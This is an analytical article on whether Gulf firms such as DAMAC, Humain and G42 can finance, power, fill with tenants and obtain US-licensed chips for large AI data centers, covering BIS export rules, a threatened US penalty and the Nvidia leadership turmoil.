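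DAMAC, Hussain Sajwani's Dubai property group, plans to build data centers far beyond the Gulf. By June it had picked sites in 13 countries for 6 GW of capacity, at a cost of about $66 billion, according to Al-Monitor's *'The Donald of Dubai'* (2026). In November Sajwani raised the target to 10 GW by the end of 2027. The target is for planned capacity, according to TradeArabia's *DAMAC targets 10GW global data centre portfolio by 2027-end*, so DAMAC could reach it by acquiring land and drawing up designs.

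### Who would pay?

The prices Gulf companies quote for AI data centers often leave out the chips, which are the most expensive part. DAMAC's $66 billion comes to $11 million per megawatt, which is typical for a building with its power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE is about $38 million per megawatt because it includes the chips.

The same gap appears in Humain's plans. In September, Al-Eqtisadiah's *Saudi Arabia's Humain targets $2.5 billion fund to build data centers*, an Arabic report based on unnamed sources, said the company's new fund would help pay for 250 MW of data centers, which could later grow to 1 GW. BSF Capital, a Riyadh investment bank, would manage the fund if the Saudi regulator approved it, and the money could be a mix of debt and equity, according to MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Plans $2.5B Saudi Data Centre Fund*. The initial $2.5 billion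 would roughly cover the buildings for 250 MW, but the buildings and chips together would cost about $9.5 billion.

Humain has several other sources of money:

- On 8 November the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund signed two loans worth up to $667 million. One, of up to $293 million, is for about 25 MW of chips. The other, of up to $373 million, is for substations and power lines that could eventually serve 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).
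- Goldman Sachs is advising on a package of at least $5.3 billion, as Ismail (2026) reported in *Goldman Sachs to arrange $5.3bn financing for Humain’s data centers*.
- AirTrunk, a data-center developer, agreed to work with Humain on sites that would need about $3 billion at first, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

If all of this money arrives and none of it overlaps, Humain will have about $11.5 billion. That would pay for about 1 GW of data center buildings without chips, or only about 300 MW with chips. Humain's target for 2030 is 1.9 GW.

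The Public Investment Fund could pay for more, but it wants its companies to rely on it less. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital at the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that Humain's plan to sell shares to the public by 2029 was partly a response to this. He warned that Humain would be selling those shares before most of its construction spending. His firm estimates that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, even if companies complete only about half of the capacity they have announced.

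Abu Dhabi is richer relative to its size. Its Mubadala fund invested $12.9 billion in AI and digitization in 2025, while Kuwait's main fund invested $6 billion and Qatar's $4 billion, according to Techweez (2026). These investments add up to about 60% of the cost of Stargate UAE's full gigawatt. The funds could afford to spend more, but they also invest elsewhere. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, is partnering with Nvidia and the French AI company Mistral on a huge data-center campus in France, according to *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The UAE also promised in its 2025 agreement with Washington to support more data-center capacity in the United States for every gigawatt it builds at home.

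American investment could also remove the main advantage of Gulf ownership. Hancock cited a Bloomberg report that G42 had held preliminary talks with US companies about selling them a majority stake, possibly to protect its supply of chips. If an American company bought control of G42, a tax on American owners could apply to Stargate UAE's buildings, which it would otherwise not cover. AirTrunk raises a similar problem because the American investment firm Blackstone owns it with a Canadian pension fund.

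### Power, cooling and staff

The usual argument for building in the Gulf is cheap electricity. Saudi Arabia charges cloud-computing companies 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour and industrial users 5.3 cents, while American industrial users pay about 9 cents on average, according to KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research center. Marks notes in *The Landlord Question* that KAPSARC also estimates a data center in Saudi Arabia costs 30% less to build and run over its lifetime.

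Cheap power can't explain a 30% saving for an AI data center. A price difference of 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour would save a 1 GW site about $370 million a year, but its chips and building would cost about $5.75 billion a year if the chips last five years and the building 20. The saving is therefore about 6% of the total cost, and even free electricity would save only about 12%. KAPSARC may have had an ordinary data center in mind, or counted cheaper land and construction as well.

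The low electricity price could also be hard to keep. Under KAPSARC's high-growth assumptions, AI data centers could use up to 11.6% of Saudi Arabia's electricity by 2030. Marks, a fellow at the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), argues that the state can easily absorb the difference between the price and the real cost of power while data centers use 1% of the supply. At 11% it might have to pass the cost on to utilities, factories or households, or charge the data centers more.

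The Gulf's hot climate offsets some of the saving. By 2027 one rack of AI servers, about the size of a refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which is harder to remove when the air outside is above 40°C. Cooling systems that evaporate water use less electricity, but much of the Gulf's fresh water comes from desalination plants, which also use energy.

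ABI Research's *A High-Stakes Pivot from Oil to Intelligence Infrastructure* lists cooling, grids that need upgrading and a shortage of skilled staff among the region's main difficulties. The staff shortage looks like the easiest to solve, because Gulf companies have long recruited engineers from abroad and a partner such as AirTrunk brings people who have built large data centers.

None of these problems would stop Gulf companies from building. But banks lend more readily for a data center that already has a long lease with a reliable tenant, so the companies' ability to borrow depends partly on their customers.

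### The case that American demand will spill over

Marks also made the fullest case that American companies will need Gulf data centers, in an analysis AGSI published in September. Marks argued that AI companies need more compute just as American communities are refusing to host data centers and the US grid is running short of capacity.

When Gallup first asked Americans about local AI data centers, from 2 to 18 March 2026, 71% opposed having one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* traced much of the opposition to environmental concerns, with half of opponents mentioning the resources that data centers use, mainly water and energy. The March survey covered 1,000 adults, and an April follow-up that asked for people's reasons covered 2,054, according to AI Nexus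 Daily's *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (2026).

A second poll, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, found that 61% of the 1,320 adult citizens surveyed from 16 June to 19 July opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in February and March. Support fell from 21% to 14%. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) also reports that New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers.

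In March, Gallup found 71% opposed and Annenberg found 49%, probably because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center. In the summer, a quarter of its respondents chose that answer. The 12-percentage-point rise in opposition is better evidence than either poll's level, because Annenberg measured it with the same question.

Marks's evidence about the grid is weaker. He cites the IEA's estimate that about 20% of planned data-center projects could face delays. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA applied that figure to capacity planned worldwide by 2030, so it doesn't show that the United States has a worse problem than other countries. Also, a delayed project may open late in Ohio instead of moving to Abu Dhabi.

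His argument about equipment is stronger. Imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and the White House has since restricted some foreign grid components. American builders may therefore wait longer for a part that every large site needs.

Marks also cites a paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, to support the view that limits at home could push a meaningful share of new capacity abroad. But the paper, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), treats the size of the shift as an open question and notes that the United States currently gets power to new sites faster than almost any other country.

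Construction forecasts also suggest that the opposition has so far done little to slow American building. The property consultancy Knight Frank expects North America's data-center capacity to grow from 40.5 GW in 2026 to 53.1 GW in 2027, according to *Data Centres*. That increase of 12.6 GW is more than the total capacity planned for the UAE campus and Humain combined. Developers are getting around slow grid connections by installing their own gas-fired generators. The IEA expects these to power 15 to 27 GW of data centers by 2030, mostly in the US.

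Some demand could still move abroad. If American companies placed only 5% of one year's growth there, that would be about 630 MW, three times the first phase of Stargate UAE.

### Would American demand survive a penalty?

The companies in AGSI's analysis are the ones Trump threatened. Whether they still come to the Gulf depends on the size of the penalty, whether it covers tenants, and how long they would otherwise wait for power in the US.

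Suppose a company can have 1 GW in Abu Dhabi now or the same capacity in the US later. The site costs $5.75 billion a year, not counting power, and the company expects to earn 50% more than that. Each year of waiting would cost it about $2.9 billion in profit. A one-time tax of 10% on a $40 billion site is $4 billion, so paying the tax would be better if the wait in the US was longer than about 17 months. At a 25% tax, the wait would have to be longer than about three and a half years.

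A company in a hurry might therefore accept a moderate tax, but only if the Gulf can build data centers faster than other places. So far it has not been especially fast. OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, and its first 200 MW should open about 19 months later.

American AI companies may also have little training work to place in the Gulf for now. They have committed most of their training compute through 2027 to suppliers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, according to Marks. He adds that a company training a model in Saudi Arabia can't be sure which country's law would govern the finished model. Running models for users is a bigger market, but Gulf data centers have to compete on price and speed with established ones in Virginia, Dublin and Singapore.

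### How large is the market without American companies?

American companies account for about $670 billion of the almost $1 trillion that companies and governments will spend on data centers worldwide, according to the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington research group. That leaves about $330 billion for everyone else, including China.

Knight Frank's forecasts give a rough idea of the same market in gigawatts. They cover every kind of data center and show where the buildings are, which may not be where the customers or owners are.

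| Region | 2025 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 32.2 GW | 53.1 GW | 20.9 GW |
| Asia | 13.0 GW | 17.6 GW | 4.6 GW |
| Europe | 10.8 GW | 14.9 GW | 4.2 GW |
| Middle East | 1.2 GW | 3.2 GW | 2.0 GW |
| South America | 0.9 GW | 1.3 GW | 0.5 GW |
| Oceania | 1.6 GW | 2.2 GW | 0.6 GW |
| Africa | 0.4 GW | 0.8 GW | 0.4 GW |

Outside North America and the Middle East, the world should add about 10 GW of data center capacity in those two years. The UAE campus and Humain's data centers are planned to total more than 11 GW, over a longer period. To fill that capacity without American companies, the Gulf companies would need to win a large share of the growth in the other five regions, and much of that growth has to stay close to its users or inside a particular country.

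#### Gulf governments and companies

Public bodies are the most dependable customers. Saudi public bodies are supposed to prefer cloud services, and some data must stay in the kingdom under Saudi rules, so Humain could win some of this business from American cloud companies if they had to pay a tax.

Marks doubts that customers in the region can fill the 1.9 GW of data centers Humain aims to have by 2030, which is four times the combined capacity of all data centers in Saudi Arabia in early 2026. Humain seems to share this concern, since its planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers or employ people in the kingdom. The fund could bring in tenants, but Humain would be paying for some of the demand itself.

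#### Europe

Europe could supply customers because it has money but is short of power. Al Majalla reported that new data centers in the European Union can wait two to ten years for a grid connection, and seven to ten in the busiest hubs. Saudi developers plan a $5 billion data-center zone on the Red Sea aimed at European companies that want to rent chips more cheaply, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR).

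One European company has already shown interest. In October, Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, according to Baxtel's *Data Center News*. NEOM described Nebius as an anchor customer, meaning a large early tenant that helps attract others. Nebius rents out compute to other companies, and its biggest customers elsewhere have included Microsoft and Meta. Some of the demand for its capacity at Oxagon may therefore also come from American companies.

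#### Asia and Africa

Many countries in South Asia and Africa are close to the Gulf and have few AI data centers. Africa's total capacity should be less than 0.8 GW in 2027, so a single Gulf campus could offer it more compute than the continent has. But that figure also shows how little African companies and governments can currently pay for. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) describes emerging markets as future customers, but American firms would be the ones selling them compute from the Gulf, which a penalty would make harder.

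DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, is much more optimistic. He expects Saudi Arabia to become one of the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026). Nanda sells data-center space, so he has a commercial interest in promoting this forecast.

#### China

Chinese AI companies are short of compute and would be natural customers. Marks thinks they could fill the Gulf's data centers more easily than anyone else. But a Gulf company that served them could lose its supply of American chips, and under the November rules it would need a US license to sell Chinese companies much compute.

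### Does distance matter?

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so every 100 kilometers between a user and a data center adds at least one millisecond to a round trip. The table gives the shortest possible times over a straight cable. Real cables take longer routes, and equipment along the way adds more delay.

| User in | From Abu Dhabi | From Virginia |
|---|---|---|
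| Mumbai | 20 ms | 130 ms |
| Nairobi | 35 ms | 120 ms |
| Frankfurt | 50 ms | 65 ms |
| Singapore | 60 ms | 155 ms |

Abu Dhabi is much better placed than Virginia to serve India and East Africa, and slightly better placed to serve Germany. A data center in Frankfurt or Singapore would be better than either for users in those cities.

The extra delay hardly matters for many uses of AI. Someone who waits five seconds for a chatbot to finish an answer won't notice another 50 milliseconds. Live voice conversations and payment checks are more sensitive to delay. Training doesn't require quick responses to users, so data centers in the Gulf can do it for companies anywhere in the world, but so can data centers in any other place with power and chips.

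### Will demand keep growing?

On the day of Trump's threat, Bardsley (2026) reported in The National's *Will demand for data centres continue growing amid the AI boom?* that some analysts expected demand for data centers to level out in the coming years. The consulting firm Strategy& has compared the spending on AI, including in the Gulf, with the glut of fiber-optic cable laid during the dotcom boom. In *The gigawatt bubble*, it warned that a bust often follows when investment far exceeds demand.

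Recent figures, however, show growing demand for AI. The IEA found that AI data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and that the main AI companies had tripled their users and increased their revenue fivefold in about a year. It expects data centers of all kinds to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly double the 2025 amount.

The forecast is uncertain because it depends on two large, opposing trends. The energy AI needs for a given task has been falling by at least 90% a year. But people are moving to heavier uses, such as video and agents that work through long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. A small change in either trend would greatly change the number of data centers the world needs.

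A slowdown would probably affect the Gulf early, because American companies would fill the data centers they own before renting more space abroad. A tax would give them another reason to do that. Gulf builders have some protection, since most of their projects are still being designed and they can postpone those cheaply.

### Would Gulf builders gain more than they lose?

A penalty could help Gulf builders by removing American competitors, but it could also hurt them by removing American tenants. The table compares these two effects for projects with published capacities. The first row includes only plans that name an American company whose role is fairly clear. The second adds xAI's data center in Saudi Arabia, which xAI may or may not own, and the other 4 GW of the UAE campus, which has no named tenants yet.

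| Plans included | American capacity that Gulf companies could replace | American tenants that Gulf companies could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Firmer plans | 50 MW (Amazon's AI zone) | 1,200 MW (Stargate UAE and Microsoft's expansion) |
| All announced plans | 550 MW | 5,200 MW |

The possible loss is 24 times the possible gain in the first row and more than nine times in the second. The estimated gain is somewhat too low because it omits Amazon's existing cloud sites and Microsoft's new Saudi region, which have no published capacity. But including xAI's data center may make the estimate too high, since xAI would be its main user and might not rent a replacement. Even with twice the estimated gain, Gulf builders would lose more than they gained if a quarter of the tenants left.

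Gulf companies would lose less on a data center they hadn't started than on one that was nearly finished. The 200 MW of capacity due to open in Abu Dhabi is the most exposed, because G42 has probably paid for the chips as well as the building. Plenty of companies would like to rent those chips, but the campus is reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, so G42 might need the US government's permission to replace OpenAI with a tenant from India or France.

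A tax that covered only American owners would instead favor Gulf landlords. Their tenants could stay, and some American companies that had planned to build abroad would rent from them. Such companies already tend to lease in new markets, according to Alvarez & Marsal.

Gulf companies could then also win business outside their own region. American developers such as Equinix and Digital Realty would owe the tax in Europe and Asia too, while DAMAC would not. Knight Frank expects 10 GW of data centers to be built outside North America and the Middle East by 2027. If American companies had planned to build a third of that, more than 3 GW would be open to other developers. DAMAC would have to compete for it with European and Asian companies, which wouldn't owe the tax either.

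## Could Gulf companies get enough AI chips?

G42 can probably get the chips it needs for now, because in July 2026 the US stopped requiring licenses for its purchases. Humain still needs licenses, and the largest approval it has announced would cover only a small part of the capacity it wants by 2030. The third premise of the opportunity argument, that Gulf companies could still get advanced chips, is therefore stronger for the UAE than for Saudi Arabia. American officials could cut off either company, regardless of who owns the data centers.

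### How an export license works

Suppose Humain orders 10,000 AI chips from Nvidia. Nvidia, or the company that builds the chips into servers, applies to BIS for a license and explains who will receive the chips, who will use them and for what. BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. It can then approve the shipment, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as limits on who may rent the compute.

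US controls still apply after the chips arrive, so Humain might need a new license to sell them to a company in Egypt or hand them to another company in Riyadh.

Gulf companies can't avoid US export controls by buying chips made outside the United States. Factories in Taiwan make many of Nvidia's chips using American technology, and the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to such products. BIS kept that rule's worldwide reach for AI chips when it rewrote other regulations in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). AMD's chips are subject to US controls too, so having a second supplier doesn't free Humain from them.

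A tax on American owners could make licensing harder. If Humain replaced Amazon as the owner of a site in Riyadh, the site might escape the tax, but BIS would have to decide whether it trusted a Saudi company with the chips.

### How many chips has Washington approved?

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain. Earlier that day Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, as Hancock recalled in Fortune a year later. Humain's approval covered less than 6% of that number. The gap is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because Humain wanted some of the chips for data centers in the United States, which don't need an export license.

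At about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, the rate in Humain's October 2026 plan, 35,000 GPUs would need about 110 MW. The table uses the same rate to estimate how many GPUs the main Gulf plans need.

| Plan | Power | GPUs needed | US permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | 64,000 | No license needed since July 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | 320,000 | No license needed since July 2026 |
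| Whole UAE–US campus | 5 GW | 1.6 million | No license needed if every user is an approved company |
| Humain's October 2026 plan | 84 MW | 27,000 | Fits within the 2025 approval |
| Humain's 2030 target | 1.9 GW | 610,000 | Needs many more licenses |

These figures are rough because newer chips may use more power each, and Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs. If the Commerce Department was counting modules, the approved chips would use about 220 MW for each company. That would cover the first phase of Stargate UAE, but still only about an eighth of Humain's target for 2030.

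Humain may have kept its October plan below 35,000 GPUs because of the approval, but limits on money or construction could explain the number equally well. BIS keeps most license decisions confidential, so Humain could have permission for more chips than it has announced.

### The UAE's easier terms

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups that help determine how easily exporters can send them sensitive goods. On 10 July 2026, it moved the UAE from two restricted groups to a favored one, A:5 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, in the Federal Register). Most countries in that group are NATO members or other allies. The UAE was the first Arab country to join, according to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE*. Saudi Arabia and Israel stayed outside the group, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*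 (2026).

The new status did not free every Emirati company from chip licenses. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a separate system in which BIS approves individual companies. Baker McKenzie explains that AI chips bound for the UAE still need a license unless the recipient and all end users are on the approved list. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* says press reports often missed this.

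Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, a Reuters report, named many of those who qualify:

- the UAE government
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, for their operations in the UAE

The investment company MGX still needs licenses, but the Commerce Department promised to "favorably review" its applications. Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them to the list, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

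Hancock (2026) noted in *U.S. export controls and Nvidia's leadership transition remain key watchpoints* that the rule set no cap on how many chips an approved company can buy. G42 could therefore order 300,000 GPUs without asking BIS, as long as Nvidia had them to sell and G42 could pay.

Stargate UAE seems to meet the conditions easily, because G42, OpenAI and Oracle all have approval. G42 would again need a license to get new chips for a tenant without approval if BIS counted that tenant as an end user. BIS has traditionally not treated renting out compute as an export, so an ordinary cloud customer might not count as an end user, but a tenant that controlled whole servers could.

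An Emirati property developer without approval could still build data centers for approved companies and let them bring in the chips. That would suit DAMAC, whose plans focus on buildings. But the approved companies include the American ones that Trump threatened to tax, so a developer that lost them as tenants would have fewer approved companies left to build for.

The July rule also gives G42 no advantage over American companies, which can bring chips into the UAE on the same terms. Trump's Commerce Department thus made it easier for Amazon, Google and Microsoft to equip data centers in the UAE four months before he threatened to penalize data centers abroad.

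#### How secure is the new status?

The UAE earned its new status partly by supporting the US in the war with Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* cited the country's support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes that began in February. It also cited the UAE's promises to protect American technology. A later administration might value the wartime help less.

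Some Democrats already oppose the arrangement. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. She said Trump's Commerce Department was now letting G42 get chips without licenses "despite reported concerns" about technology reaching China. Her accusation gives the new Democratic majority a reason to investigate the July rule even if no chips have gone missing.

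A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the rule would end debate within the administration over licenses for companies such as G42. Officials who distrust G42 can no longer simply delay its applications. They would have to persuade the government to change the rule, which is harder but may not take long. BIS filed its next big chip rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

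### What the November rule changes

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Because the chips themselves didn't move, BIS did not require a license.

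The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap. It also dealt with rerouted chips and chips that Chinese companies design for foreign factories.

#### Rented access

Suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center that they know will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies from Macau or any of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company registered in Dubai counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

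BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's older H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the limit. They would draw around 1 MW, about the size of Humain's Nvidia cloud in September. Epoch AI estimates that the finished Stargate UAE will have the computing power of about 2 million H100s, so G42 would reach the limit by giving Chinese companies less than 0.04% of it.

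Splitting the work between sites may not avoid the limit, which also applies to linked data centers that share workloads. The rule also covers chips already installed. If a Gulf data center starts selling large amounts of compute to Chinese companies next year, its owner or operator will need a license. For data centers that already do so, the owner or operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue.

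The rule doesn't ban Chinese customers outright, because BIS will judge applications case by case. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which a Chinese online retailer might use to suggest products. But Gulf operators can't plan a 1 GW site around customers who each need BIS approval.

G42's approved status probably doesn't protect it from this part of the rule, because the new license requirement depends on who uses the chips and applies "wherever located". The requirement BIS removed in July was based on where the chips were going.

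Operators will also have to investigate their customers' owners. That could be difficult in Dubai, where many foreign companies have local subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster warned that BIS had made "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data-center deals involving Chinese users, so an operator that has served such users could face questions even if it drops them now.

#### Rerouted chips

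The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that someone will divert them. No Gulf state is on that list, but the rule also restored older license requirements for another country group, D:4, which has long included Saudi Arabia and included the UAE until July.

The new limits might send some business from Southeast Asia to the Gulf, but probably not much. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in all five countries as long as their suppliers file certain reports, so Microsoft can keep installing chips in Malaysia without a license. A Malaysian or Indian company might instead rent compute from G42, which has easier access to chips. The Chinese companies that were renting in Southeast Asia face the same restrictions in Abu Dhabi.

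The UAE could also lose what it gained in July. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond by restricting their exports to the US, requiring new chip licenses or downgrading their status. One large smuggling case in Dubai could therefore harm G42 even if G42 was not involved.

#### Chip designs

The last main part of the rule concerns factories that make advanced chips for other companies. Under US rules, a factory must presume that certain advanced designs are for controlled AI chips unless it can show otherwise. BIS reduced the number of ways a factory can show otherwise, mainly to stop Chinese designers from using factories in other countries.

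This hardly affects a Gulf company that buys finished chips from Nvidia or AMD. It could matter if a Saudi company designed its own AI chip and wanted a Taiwanese factory to make it, because BIS applied the stricter treatment to designers in countries that need licenses for AI chips. Gulf companies are therefore unlikely to escape American controls by designing their own chips.

### The chip bills in Congress

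Congress was considering three bills that could tighten controls further. The AI Overwatch Act would give lawmakers a say over chip exports to countries such as China, somewhat like the one they have over arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location. The MATCH Act deals mainly with chipmaking equipment.

None of them had become law by 18 November. Their supporters were trying to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which almost always passes. Hancock reported that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had urged Congress to pass the bills, and that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the defense bill. With support from both parties, some of the measures could become law even if Trump dislikes them.

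The Chip Security Act would probably affect the Gulf most directly, because it would apply to exported chips whether or not the buyer needs a license. It might also help G42 and Humain. If Nvidia could show that every chip was still in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, the companies' critics would have less reason to worry about smuggling, although they still wouldn't know who was renting the chips.

### Does the turmoil at Nvidia help the Gulf?

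Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily, according to Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO's resignation mean for the Middle East's AI buildout?* (2026).

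The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. According to NPR, it cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk. Trump, who had publicly supported Huang throughout, claimed credit.

On 3 December Huang apologized at a Senate hearing for falling short of the company's standards. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) also reported that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that he testified that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, but senators signaled they would keep investigating.

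#### What analysts expected before Huang returned

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the Gulf's deals would survive Huang's departure but lose momentum without him as the "main driver". He told Hancock that Nvidia's relationship with the region was "pretty solid and institutional", because the deals with G42 and Humain were based on agreements between governments.

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies the geopolitics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, similarly thought that Huang's personal relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard to replace quickly. He assumed that Nvidia would honor its contracts but pay more attention to compliance and make "fewer splashy announcements of new deals".

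Huang's return removes much of the concern about lost relationships. Winter-Levy's prediction about compliance still looks plausible, because Nvidia now faces a Senate investigation as well as a new rule. The company may want to know more about Humain's customers before it ships another 27,000 GPUs.

#### More scrutiny, but no more chips

The National's argument that turmoil at Nvidia could give regional companies an edge is hard to reconcile with these events. Gulf companies would gain an edge only if the turmoil hurt their competitors more. American cloud companies buy the same chips, but they have longer relationships with Nvidia and don't need export licenses to use the chips at home.

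The crisis didn't leave Nvidia with spare chips either. Five days after Huang resigned, Nvidia announced that its quarterly revenue had slightly more than doubled in a year, to $116 billion, according to Hancock. Demand is strong enough that Nvidia doesn't need to replace lost customers by offering Humain better prices or quicker delivery.

The scandal's clearest effect on the Gulf so far is the November rule, which Hancock called Washington's first policy response. BIS may have intended to act anyway, since Wiley's lawyers described the rule as "long-awaited". But if the scandal made BIS act sooner, Gulf operators have already lost easy access to Chinese customers because of it.

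Gulf states could benefit if Washington's new suspicion fell mostly on their rivals. That has happened to some extent, since Southeast Asia faces limits and the UAE has kept its favorable status. Saudi Arabia has less to gain because it still needs BIS to approve its chips, and officials now have more reason to be careful.

### Could China supply the chips instead?

Chinese companies already run a good deal of the Gulf's digital infrastructure. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) says Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centers and equipped telecom networks in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain over nearly a decade. China is also influential in smart-city projects such as NEOM.

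Chinese technology companies are still expanding in the Gulf. In September 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would add data-center capacity and AI services across the UAE. In Riyadh, Lenovo unveiled the first laptop from its Saudi factory, which is part of a $2 billion partnership with a subsidiary of the Public Investment Fund.

Most of this infrastructure does ordinary computing, which needs much less powerful chips than training a leading AI model. The US already required a license to send advanced AI chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, so Alibaba can't fill its Dubai data centers with GB300s as G42 can. It would have to use Chinese chips, weaker American ones or space on someone else's machines.

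#### How good are Chinese chips?

Huawei's AI chips are much slower than Nvidia's. In September 2025, Huawei announced the Ascend 950, a chip for 2026 that would perform about one million billion calculations a second at a precision common in AI work. Each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 system performs about five times as many.

Huawei makes up for this by connecting very large numbers of chips. That takes more electricity and equipment, but the Gulf has cheaper power than most places, so it could bear the extra cost better than Europe. Software is another obstacle, since many AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt them to Huawei's.

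Chinese chips would be useful for some of the work Gulf customers need. A ministry chatbot that answers questions about permits, for example, doesn't need the fastest chips. Several of the best AI models that anyone can download are Chinese, and Huawei's Ascend chips can run some of them. But a data center full of Ascend chips would be of little use to OpenAI or Microsoft, the kind of tenants G42 designed its campus for.

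#### Could China make enough of them?

China would have trouble supplying the Gulf on the scale that Humain and G42 plan. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. Huawei has an interest in disputing that estimate, and its output has probably grown since. But Huawei would have to supply about 3 million of its Ascend 950 chips to match the 610,000 Nvidia GPUs in Humain's 2030 target.

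Chinese companies would compete for the same chips. Supply seems to be short, since Chinese AI companies have rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which they probably wouldn't do if Huawei could sell them enough good chips at home. If China had chips to spare, its government could send a symbolic shipment to Riyadh for political reasons, but that wouldn't be enough to fill a gigawatt data center.

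#### What would the Gulf risk?

A Gulf company that bought Huawei's AI chips would risk losing its supply of American chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. BIS could also refuse Humain's next license or take G42 off the approved list without proving a violation.

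If Humain bought enough Ascend chips to fill 50 MW and Washington then refused to license the rest of its Nvidia order, Humain would gain a modest amount of slower compute and lose the chips for a much larger data center. Buying the Ascend chips therefore makes sense only for a company that expects to lose its American chips anyway.

The Gulf states may gain more from threatening to buy Chinese chips than from buying them. American officials want the region to use American technology, so Saudi Arabia can argue that strict limits would push it toward Huawei. The threat works best if Humain never carries it out, and it becomes less convincing as Humain installs more American equipment.

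### The dispute over security

The Washington Institute, a research group on Middle East policy, published *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* the day before Trump's threat. In it, senior fellow Elizabeth Dent welcomed the November rule but argued that it left the US exposed in the Gulf, where companies with extensive Chinese ties would run data centers full of American chips.

Besides smuggling, Dent worried that China could get access through a contractor, a cloud customer, or hardware and software connected to American systems, possibly without the Gulf company's knowledge. For example, a technician who maintains the cooling system might be able to reach the network that controls the servers. A license that names only the data center's owner wouldn't prevent such access.

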